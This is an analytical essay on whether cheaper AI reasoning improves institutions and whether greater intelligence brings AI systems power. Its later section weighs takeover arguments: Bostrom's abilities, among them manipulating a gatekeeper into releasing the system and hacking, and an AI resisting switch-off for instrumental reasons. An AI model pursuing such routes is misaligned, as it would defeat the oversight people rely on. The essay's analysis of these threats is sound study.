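Andrew Hall's hopes rest more on competence than on persuasion. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he compares AI to the printing press, which made information cheap and, according to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, led to modern democracy. He cites a study by James Snyder and David Strömberg, which found that where American newspapers covered members of Congress more closely, voters knew more about them and the members worked harder. AI could extend this to matters that no newspaper covers. A personal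 AI delegate could monitor every council meeting, tell its owner about decisions that affect her, file official comments and claim benefits she did not know about.

This addresses part of Olson's problem. Five hundred water sellers can beat a million residents partly because only the sellers read the council's agenda. If every resident had a delegate that read it for free, councillors could no longer count on going unnoticed.

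Hall reports several faults in present systems, all of which he thinks research can solve. In Japan, AI models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but few established newspapers. When he used AI to recommend votes at shareholder meetings, its advice largely matched that of professional advisers, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse it. Agents expressed different political views after he gave them repetitive, grinding work. And the company that makes a delegate can alter it at any time, which is a problem if the delegate's owner wants to complain about that company.

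He does not claim the same for conflicts of values, and better information may even sharpen conflicts of interest. If a tenant's delegate tells her that a local building rule adds 100 dollars to her monthly rent, she has a new reason to fight the homeowners who benefit from it. The rule may then change, which could well be an improvement, but the change would come from more people joining the fight.

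### Better rules or smarter members

Designing rules is also intellectual work, and researchers can study it using groups of AI agents. With these groups, unlike with a parliament, an experimenter can keep the rules and replace the members with smarter ones, or keep the members and change the rules. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, compared the two changes on a series of artificial tasks. Han's "institution" is a set of rules about who sees which information, which reports count as evidence, how the group keeps its shared record, and in what form the final decision-maker receives that record.

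In one task, the group had to find the right answer among 12, using 16 cards that each ruled some answers out. No agent saw enough cards to solve the puzzle alone. Under Han's rules, the agents copied out their cards, a check removed any copying errors, and the results went into one shared table. With three agents holding two cards each, 36 percent of the decisive clues reached the table and the group was right 26 percent of the time. With four agents holding four different cards each, every clue reached it and the group was always right. A small language model working under these rules scored 58 percentage points higher than a model almost nine times its size working without them, because some clues never reached the larger model.

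The other tasks introduced different problems. When false records contaminated the evidence, a group that checked each record was always right, while one that only reasoned for longer was always wrong. When several reports repeated the same mistake, voting and debate preserved it. The small model did 68 points better than the large one by checking the reports against the original records. Han also simulated dishonest agents who reported whatever suited them. Auditing one report in ten raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 percent, a bigger gain than came from giving the agents better private information. But even severe penalties made no difference when an audit could not show whether a report was false.

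Some results favoured intelligence. Han tried three of the tasks on more capable models and compared working rules with deliberately broken ones. The working rules added nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because the model could do the same sorting and checking by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained something from them, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. The tests were small, with ten runs for each combination, and stronger models have come out since. Han concludes that a rule's advantage depends on how capable the members are and may disappear as they improve.

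In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) explain in theory why smarter members may not make a better group. They model firms whose workers, human or AI, have separate skills at tasks and at working together. A firm's competence at tasks is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in each task skill, so the weaker skill limits it. A programmer who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 in both would therefore be more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than the team.

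Skill at working together determines how large a firm can usefully grow. In their worked example, the size that gives the most output per worker is

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination skill. At 0.75, the value they give the specialists, the best size is 6. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 1 or above there is no limit. Competence does not appear in the formula. Making everyone twice as good at their tasks doubles the output of a six-person firm but gives it no reason to hire a seventh.

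Imas and colleagues think today's AI is much better at tasks than at coordination. They cite research from 2025 in which teams of language models failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because agents lost information when handing over work or pursued different aims. They see no reason this must last, since copies of one model can share everything they know and pursue the same goal. They stress that their scenarios follow from their model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

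### What groups of AI agents can tell us about people

Studies like Han's can show that a rule works for the reason its designer gives. Han broke each rule while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, and the benefit usually disappeared. Such studies also make it more plausible that some human committees fail because of how information moves through them, however talented their members are. Psychologists had found a similar problem in human groups, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one member has.

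The agents are a poor guide to conflicts of interest because most of them have no conflicting interests. When Han gave real language models the chance to misreport in their own favour, they never did so in 2,400 decisions, so all the evidence on dishonesty comes from simulated cheats. The firms that Imas and colleagues describe hire people who accept the wage on offer, and those who don't can go elsewhere. But a city has to include residents who want opposite things and have nowhere else to go. If copies of one AI model represented those residents, the copies might understand each other perfectly and still disagree, because each would be arguing for a different person's claim.

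AI agents can also govern themselves badly even when nothing is at stake. Hall gave a group of agents different goals and asked them to write their own rules. Their constitution grew from fewer than 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done.

Han imposed the rules in the experiments, and no agent could vote them down, bribe the auditor or refuse to hand over a card. Human institutions have to overcome resistance from the people they would restrain. A very intelligent adviser could probably design a better audit for a water authority, and might even find a way to get the council to pass it, but the officials who now take money from the water sellers would also vote on it.

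## Where cheaper reasoning has already paid off and where it has not

Experiments with groups of AI agents leave out most of what makes human institutions hard to change. The years since 2024 offer a larger test, because AI became much more capable and the price of many kinds of reasoning fell for everyone at about the same time. Results should have jumped in fields held back mainly by a lack of reasoning, and improved much less where something else was scarcer. This is a rough test because nobody assigned AI to fields at random, but the differences between fields are large.

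### Mathematics and software

The biggest jump came in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that people and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal models.

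OpenAI published 372 mathematical results on one day in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at 100 to 1,000 dollars per result. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so more than nine in ten remained unsolved at that cost.

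It would be hard to find a clearer case of intelligence as the binding constraint than the famous problems. Able people had wanted to solve them for decades and needed no laboratory or permission to do so. The answers came when more reasoning became available.

The benefit to anyone outside mathematics is less clear so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The old method takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and the new one raises the logarithm to the power 0.9999999999999. Even if the new method has no extra overhead, it saves less than a billionth of the work on any signal a computer could store. Aaronson is confident that practical uses would follow once mathematicians understood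 the papers' ideas.

Formally verifying a program means proving that it has some property on every possible input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. This used to take experts years, so hardly anyone did it. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that a computer runs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Attackers can now use AI to find such bugs too, which makes the proofs more valuable.

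As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is the specification, the exact statement of what a program should do. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer Alperen Keles (2026) compares a database to a car's engine, because an engineer can state precisely what an engine must do, and a user interface to the car's seat, because no formula defines a good seat.

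Government software often has to meet both technical requirements and requirements that depend on legal or political decisions. A proof that a pension program never crashes does not show that it pays a widow the right amount. Proving that would also require someone to define the right amount for every possible widow, and the hard cases may need a court ruling or a vote in parliament.

### Too many papers for the readers

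The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026 the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665, even though the organisers had limited each author to five. The programme committee explained that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now publishes every submission under its authors' names and requires a video of one author explaining the work.

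If each paper gets three reviews, the extra submissions need about 2,600 more reviews from a community that has not doubled in size. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) describes the same surge in submissions across scholarly publishing, where AI has made both papers and reviews easier to write. STOC lets reviewers use AI, which might help them keep up, but the committee also wants people to understand the results, and a machine cannot do that for them.

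So the scarcity of understanding depends partly on what mathematicians want. A conference that cared only about true theorems could accept every theorem whose formal proof passed a computer check. Aaronson mentions that people could leave the understanding and the applications to AI too, though he would rather keep people at the centre.

In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagines how progress could stall even if AI became far better than people at mathematics, though he says he does not predict this. Universities reward mathematicians for papers and solved conjectures because these used to be good evidence of expertise. Litt calls them "mispriced" now that a model can produce several short papers a day. Much of the work is also duplicated, as when three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously.

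Several colleagues have told Litt that they no longer discuss unfinished work, because models can nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. Sharing a half-finished proof was less risky when finishing it took more work. Keeping quiet benefits each mathematician but probably harms mathematics as a whole. Models have therefore created a small version of the collective-action problem that Olson described, in a fairly cooperative profession.

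Good questions may also run short. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but lacking drinking water. Anyone can invent endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but very few of them would teach us anything.

### The American economy

The economy as a whole has seen nothing like the jump in mathematics. Americans are spending about 840 billion dollars a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or roughly 2.5 percent of national income. Using a model that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting, the economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, mainly because three quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom, the total is about 0.6 percent.

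These numbers measure the effect of spending money, not of using AI, so the 0.3 percent in Furman's model would be the same if the finished data centres did nothing useful. Cheaper reasoning should eventually raise productivity, and Furman thinks this is starting to happen. But he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his calculation.

Federal Reserve economists came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They completed most of their analysis in June, and judge that AI has so far had a small effect on productivity growth and that the recent rise in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. They find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

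A small total gain could mean that AI helps only a little wherever people use it, or that it helps a lot but few places use it. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which favours the second explanation but does not rule out the first. The weak-link growth models would also predict modest gains even with heavier use.

### Medicines and public offices

AI has helped more with some stages of drug development than with others. A 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues in *Drug Discovery Today* found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had passed the first phase of clinical trials, which mainly tests safety. This was well above the industry's usual rate. About 40 percent had passed the second phase, which gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works, and that was no better than usual. The sample was small and the software is now old.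 Still, the pattern makes sense if the software was good at designing molecules but nobody knew enough about which process in the body to target.

Even a well-chosen drug has to go through trials, and a trial that checks whether patients survive another five years takes at least five years. If a company needs five years to find a drug and seven to test it, instant discovery would only cut the wait from twelve years to seven. But many drugs fail in trials, so choosing better candidates would also help. If one in ten succeeds now and AI raised that to two in ten, the number of new medicines would double even if trials took just as long.

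The evidence from public services is thinner and comes mostly from office tools. About 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant in late 2024, and the Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that they believed it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of the assistant over the same months and found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

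The models behind that assistant were much weaker than today's. A better assistant might save an hour a day, but people waiting for a decision would not notice unless somebody reorganised the work so that the hour went on their cases.

### From a new model to a changed office

Before most of the recent advances, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offered an explanation for slow results of this kind. It places AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society through slow changes in how people worked. This position is now known as the normal-technology view.

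Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns those methods into usable products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy as organisations change around it. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so invention can accelerate without speeding up the later stages. They therefore expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

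A disability benefits office illustrates how this could work. A laboratory releases a model that reads doctors' letters more accurately than a clerk. A software company then has to build a product that works with the office's old case files and keeps them private, and the office has to find the money and run a tender. When the product arrives, the clerks fit it into their existing routine, so they finish each letter in a minute but still wait a week for a supervisor to sign it. Claimants get a faster answer only when the office changes who may approve a claim. A better model released the following year would not shorten the wait for a signature.

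The same account fits the jump in mathematics, where a proof is complete as soon as it is correct and no office has to adopt it. The later stages matter again when somebody wants to use the theorem, which is roughly the stage Aaronson thinks the new results have reached.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when much stronger models were available. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still think human and organisational change will determine how fast it affects society.

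Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck and with people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, some predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials take years, but ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing or whether regulators could work differently.

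This makes the view more useful to a health minister but harder to test, because the slow arrival of new medicines can be attributed to bottlenecks and their fast arrival to someone having removed the bottlenecks. Testing the view would require naming the bottleneck in advance and predicting how long it will last. The original essay at least gave a timescale of decades.

### Two years is a short time

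The history of electricity gives the best-known reason not to judge AI yet. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Owners often began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor, and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had given machines their own motors and built new factories around the flow of work.

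An observer in 1900 could easily have concluded that factories did not lack power. Smith (2026) recalls in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that Paul Krugman made a similar mistake in 1998, when he predicted that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. Information technology was already driving a productivity boom at the time. Carollo and colleagues find little effect from AI today, but they think it is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity later.

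The history of electricity supports Narayanan and Kapoor as much as it supports their critics, since they also expect large effects after a long delay. It counts against anyone who treats small gains now as proof that the gains will always be small. But people can say "it is still early" no matter how long the large gains fail to appear. The argument would be more convincing if the firms and offices that have reorganised around AI were pulling ahead of those that merely bought it.

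AI might also shorten the delay. A dynamo could not redesign the factory, but an AI can write the software that connects it to the benefits office's old files. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a 500,000-line program that AI helped move from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also expect cheap machine reasoning to make the remaining human tasks into bottlenecks, which would increase the economic pressure to automate those as well.

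That pressure is strongest on a company whose competitors have already automated. A benefits office has no competitors, and its supervisor may have good reasons for wanting to sign every letter. AI could draft new approval rules in an afternoon, but the office might then spend two years negotiating them with its staff.

### Why mathematics is a poor guide to politics

Comparing mathematics with politics cannot show which difference between them matters, because they differ in two ways. First, many people can block a reform such as a water system, unlike a correct proof. Someone who thinks politics lacks agreement more than intelligence could point to this difference. Second, people or computers can check mathematical answers, but when a city raises its water charges and illness falls, residents can argue for years about whether the charges, the weather or a new clinic deserves the credit.

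Cases that differ in only one respect are more informative.

| | Few people can block it | Many people can block it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can check whether it worked** | Open problems in mathematics: a large jump | Self-driving cars: resistance despite a better safety record |
| **Success is hard to judge** | Open-ended AI research: reviewers rejected the agents' papers | A peace settlement or a new constitution |

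Kapoor and colleagues note that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, which suggests that opposition can slow a technology even when its success is measurable. In their own tests, AI agents carried out open-ended research on AI and wrote papers about it, but expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Opposition cannot explain that failure, because no union or ministry blocked the work.

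Both differences therefore probably matter, but one example of each is limited evidence. Self-driving cars also need expensive hardware and years of work on local roads, which would slow their spread even if everybody welcomed them. The agents in the research test may have been too weak, in which case later models would do better.

Medicines do not fit neatly into the table, because a trial can show whether a drug works but takes years. The speed of a check matters as well as its certainty. A researcher who can check an idea in a minute can discard thousands of bad ones in a week, while one who must wait five years for a result has to choose ideas much more carefully at the start.

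The whole test has a more serious problem. Developers improve models partly by giving them tasks that a computer can mark and rewarding the answers that pass, so checkable answers help a model become good at a field as well as helping people trust its output. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The price of reasoning about prime numbers has probably fallen much further than the price of reasoning about how to get a water reform past a hostile council.

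If so, politics has not yet received the better reasoning whose effect the test is supposed to measure, and slow progress there is weak evidence that such reasoning would be useless. Persuasion is a partial exception, since AI is already more persuasive in writing than professional canvassers. But researchers can measure persuasion within minutes, while it may take a generation to see whether a political settlement works.

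A fairer test would keep the problem and the AI the same and change only the number of people who can block a decision. Suppose fifty cities used the same system to plan their water supply. In half of them, an independent water authority could set charges by itself, and in the other half, the council had to vote on every increase. If the first group laid its pipes much sooner, the council votes were probably a large part of the obstacle. If both groups moved quickly, the cities had mostly lacked a plan, as optimists about AI would expect. If neither group laid any pipes, researchers would still have to find out whether the plans were bad or the cities had no money to carry them out.

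## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

An AI that planned the water supply for fifty cities could be the best hydraulic engineer in the world and still need city councils to approve its plans. Many people who worry about AI doubt that a much more intelligent system would keep depending on human approval. They think humans control the planet because of their intelligence, and that a more intelligent machine would end up controlling humans unless somebody stopped it.

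### What counts as power

The idea of power as getting one's way even when others resist comes from work by the sociologist Max Weber published in the early 1920s. Weber did not mind where the ability comes from, so muscles, money and charm all count. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl turned the idea into something researchers could measure. On his account, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do:

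power of A over B = P(B does it | A acts) − P(B does it | A does not act)

Suppose a driver parked at a school gate has a 20 percent chance of moving his van unprompted and a 90 percent chance if a traffic warden tells him to. The warden's power over him in this matter is the difference, 0.7. A passer-by whose request leaves the chance at 20 percent has none.

Weber and Dahl were describing power over other people. Philosophers also speak of "power to", the ability to bring something about whether or not anyone has to give way. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), added the ability to shape what other people want so that they never resist. This is hard to detect because it requires judging what those people would otherwise have wanted.

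A person can have one kind of power without the others. A well-digger who lives alone outside a river town can get all the water she needs, but nobody in the town does anything differently because of her. The guard on the town's only bridge can turn back anyone he likes, but he cannot dig a well. The schoolteacher gives adults no orders, but after thirty years of her lessons most residents think it disgraceful to leave, so few come to the bridge.

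An AI that designs good medicines has the power to do something, but nobody has to obey it. If it also ran the factory and could stop deliveries, it would have power over patients and ministers. A chatbot that millions of teenagers ask what to study might shape what a generation wants without giving orders. The case for expecting intelligence to bring power is strongest for the power to do things, because intelligence is for working out how to achieve goals, while power over people needs a separate argument.

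### From gorillas to machines

The usual argument starts from other animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. In steps, it runs:

1. Humans dominate other animals.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. AI will become far more intelligent than humans.
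4. Greater intelligence will do for AI what it did for humans.
5. So AI will come to dominate humans unless somebody prevents it.

Few people dispute the first step, although humans have not been able to eradicate mosquitoes. In support of the third, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. They wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. *The Problem* predicts AI that surpasses people in economic, scientific and military capacities. If surpassing people militarily means being able to defeat them, this premise is not about intelligence alone, since winning a war also takes weapons.

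The fourth step generalises from the single case of gorillas and human beings, which differs from that of people and AI. People build AI systems, inspect and retrain them, and supply their electricity, whereas gorillas could do none of this with human beings.

Besides making the gorilla comparison, Bostrom listed six abilities that a superintelligence could use to gain power. The first two columns of the table below summarise his list, and the third adds what each ability would need from the outside world.

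| Ability | What it could bring | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Better performance at everything else | Computing power |
| Strategy | Distant goals, even against clever opponents | Some way of acting on the plan |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, or a gatekeeper who lets it out | People willing to listen |
| Hacking | Computers, money and control of infrastructure | A network connection and a flaw to exploit |
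| Technology research | Weapons and surveillance | Laboratories, factories and materials |
| Economic productivity | Wealth to buy influence and services | Customers and a way to hold money |

One ability can supply what another lacks. Stolen money can pay for laboratory time, and a persuaded engineer can provide a network connection. The list of abilities is therefore a better argument than the comparison with gorillas, because it describes how power might grow from a small beginning. But the machine can only begin if somebody gives it that initial power or fails to guard it.

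### Pinker's gadgets and Alexander's succession of models

Steven Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, which animals have a little of, people have more of and machines will have the most of. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but argued there that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In an earlier essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets". People have gadgets for finding food and winning friends, while computers can simulate the climate or sort millions of accounting records, so in his view it is confused to ask which has more intelligence.

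His best examples come from a debate four years earlier. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, proposed a clear case of superintelligence, a machine that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas. In the early 1950s Einstein believed that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell proposed that America threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to one. A faster Russell would have given the same advice, only sooner. These examples count against the idea that brilliance in physics or logic carries over into politics, as it would have to in order to bring power.

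Alexander (2026) answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will surpass human beings. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but knows of no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level.

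He adds evidence that abilities go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and across primate species. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. In 2022 Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the previous one's blunders, such as failing to count three trophies on a table. Alexander points out that GPT-4 could solve such problems and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

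The evidence so far supports Alexander's view that models would keep improving. Pinker admitted in 2022 that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. But a model can improve at every ability without improving equally fast at each. Suppose that over six generations a model became a hundred times better at mathematics but only a tenth better at judging what a hostile council will accept. Each generation would still beat the last at both, and a researcher would find that the two abilities rose together. The evidence that AI does much better on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones suggests that some gap of this kind exists. Alexander's argument therefore supports the third step more firmly than the fourth, which depends on the abilities in Bostrom's list.

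Pinker's point about observation has a similar limit. Even Aaronson's artificial Einstein would have to wait for slow experiments, which would hold back the technology research in Bostrom's list. But outmanoeuvring an opponent only requires knowing more than the opponent does, and human opponents have to wait for experiments too. A chess champion beats an amateur even though both can see the whole board.

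### Being clever and wanting to rule

A machine that could dominate people might not want to. Pinker argues that the fear of such a machine confuses intelligence with motivation, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Humans want to beat rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive, but engineers who build a reasoning machine do not have to give it those desires.

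The standard reply, called instrumental convergence, is that an AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. An AI whose only goal was to cure a disease would have reason to acquire laboratories and to stop anyone from switching it off before it had finished.

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects that people use the term too loosely for it to predict much, and that predictions of this kind, made before there was any evidence, have seldom come true. Arepo thinks people rely on it too heavily when they forecast an AI takeover. The criticism is fair when applied to the claim that *any* goal would lead an AI to seek power. An AI whose only aim is to translate one letter gains nothing by owning a power station. The idea of instrumental convergence is more convincing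 for systems that pursue large aims over a long time, such as keeping a company profitable for ten years, and companies have obvious reasons to want such systems.

People who want to dominate could also use machines to control the rest of humanity, as Wiener feared in 1950. A dictator could do this with an obedient superintelligence that had no ambition of its own. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and the wish to dominate is a good reason to doubt that machines will seize power for themselves, but it is no reason to doubt that their owners would use them to do so.

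Pinker also argues that a machine that did want power would remain an "impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated by building its processors, supplying its electricity and connecting it to robots. In Robbins's (2026) satirical summary of the dispute, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker treats this dependence as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand power to the machine.

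Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes at length from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In its darker ending, an AI waits until people believe they have made it safe. It then cures most diseases, ends poverty and covers the prairies with factories before killing almost everyone. Pinker finds this kind of story preposterous. In the story, the AI overcomes its dependence because people trust it and it then builds factories, not because it thinks harder in the vat. The disagreement over the vat is thus largely about how people will behave, which can't be determined from *g* or the mathematics of faster models.

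### The explorers who starved among plenty

The second step of the argument, that humans dominate because they are more intelligent, is also disputable. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha fed them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers learned to gather and grind it. They ate plenty but wasted away, probably because they left out the steps that counter a substance in the plant that destroys vitamin B1, and both men died. The Yandruwandha did not need to know any chemistry, because each generation had learned the method from the one before.

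The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that people owe their dominance more to accumulated culture and cooperation than to individual brainpower. He also cites experiments in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. The timing of human dominance fits his account, since people have had roughly modern brains for perhaps 200,000 years, but for most of that time they lived in small bands and had nothing like their present control over other species.

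If Henrich is right, a single machine with an enormous IQ might fare no better than Burke and Wills. But AIs can work together. Aaronson imagined thousands of sped-up copies of great thinkers interacting, and copies of one model can share what they learn without years of schooling. They also start with much of human culture, because developers train them on an immense amount of human writing. So Henrich's account weakens the original argument but suggests another, in which whoever accumulates knowledge and cooperates best will dominate.

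That version is stronger but also has gaps. Much useful knowledge has never been written down, as was once true of how to prepare nardoo. Teams of language models have coordinated badly in tests, although they may improve. Copies that cooperate well could just as easily work with people as against them. The picture of one species dominating another also leaves out partnerships like that of humans and dogs, who hunted together for thousands of years.

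### What a system is allowed to touch

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat power as the ability to change one's environment. They note that modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can do far more because of their knowledge and tools. They therefore argue that an AI system's power depends on what people let it control as well as on its ability. They recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does and keeping the means to stop it.

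Ordinary software shows the difference between intelligence and power. A chess program can beat any person but has no effect on anything outside the game. In August 2012, a faulty trading program lost Knight Capital, an American brokerage, about 440 million dollars in 45 minutes. The program was not intelligent, but it had permission to buy and sell shares.

Pinker makes a related claim, that norms and institutions determine how free people are and technology hardly matters. He cites governments that burned heretics when people wrote with quills and jailed Bertrand Russell for his pacifism in the age of the wireless, whereas the countries with the most advanced technology today tend to be the freest. The comparison between countries is weak evidence, because rich countries are more likely to have both good technology and secure rights. The historical cases are better evidence, and they at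 least show that repression does not require advanced technology.

The trouble with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is that a system's access does not stay fixed as its ability grows. A company has little reason to let a mediocre system manage its accounts, but good reason to let an excellent one do so, especially if a rival already has. A system skilled at hacking might also gain access that nobody meant to give it. Engineers can do a lot to prevent that, but limiting the access people grant willingly depends on whether, and for how long, they keep turning down something useful.

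### Chief executives and politicians in Sweden

Swedish military tests provide some direct evidence on whether the cleverest people end up in charge. For decades, the military tested nearly every Swedish man at age 18. The written tests covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist then interviewed each conscript and scored his noncognitive ability, which includes persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

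Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the scores of 1.3 million men to the jobs they held between 2004 and 2010. About 26,000 of them ran a company during those years. The researchers counted a company as large if its assets were at least 10 billion kronor, or 1.3 billion dollars. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Roughly 220,000 of the men were in that top 17 percent.

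More intelligent men were more likely to become chief executives of large companies. About 17 percent of these chief executives came from the top 4 percent of scorers, so a man in that group was about four times as likely as the average man to hold such a post. But the psychologist's score better predicted who became a chief executive. When Adams and colleagues combined the two scores with height, weighting each by its effect on appointments, the median large-company chief executive ranked in the top 5 percent. More than a hundred times as many managers had a better combination than that median but did not get such a post during the seven-year study. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives received.

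Politicians also tend to be more intelligent than average. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2016) used Swedish records to compare municipal politicians with the whole population, and found that the politicians were on average significantly smarter and better leaders. The difference remained when they allowed for family background, which matters because high scores could otherwise reflect a family's money and connections.

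Intelligence helps people reach powerful positions, but many clever people never get there, and some may not want to. According to Science Norway, a research news site, Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect that many of the smartest people would think the pay isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty of running a company. That fits Pinker's distinction between ability and ambition.

These findings may be a poor guide to the effects of machines. Before offices had computers, quickness at arithmetic probably made little difference to which clerk became head of the office. That would have been a badly misleading basis for predicting the effect of computers, which were a million times faster and changed nearly everything about office work, although they did not take charge of offices.

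Even the cleverest of the Swedish men had one body, needed sleep and could hold only one conversation at a time, so the data include nobody with the advantages of a system that runs as thousands of copies. The men could also all own shares, sign contracts and stand for the council, which machines legally cannot do. We therefore cannot tell from conscription records whether the advantages machines might have would matter more than their lack of these rights.

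### A genius in a cell and an adviser at court

Intelligence alone is not enough for power. A genius in solitary confinement, with no visitors or post, may have all six of the abilities in Bostrom's list, but she can use them only to think, because everything in the table's third column is outside her cell.

A brilliant prisoner whose guard enjoys conversation might learn what he fears and what he owes, and persuade him to carry a letter. Her intelligence becomes very useful once she has somebody to use it on. Real prisoners have done much more with telephones. The Primeiro Comando da Capital, a Brazilian gang, began in a São Paulo prison in 1993, and in May 2006 its jailed leaders organised attacks that brought much of the city to a standstill. They had thousands of followers, and mobile phones that had been smuggled in. A prisoner of ordinary intelligence who has followers and a phone is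 more powerful than a genius who has neither.

Developers seldom keep an AI isolated, because a system nobody can consult is useless to them. AI systems already talk to the public, and in writing they are more persuasive than professional canvassers. An AI is therefore less like a genius in solitary confinement than like one who can talk to her guard, except that most people in the guard's position have asked for the AI's help and are glad of it.

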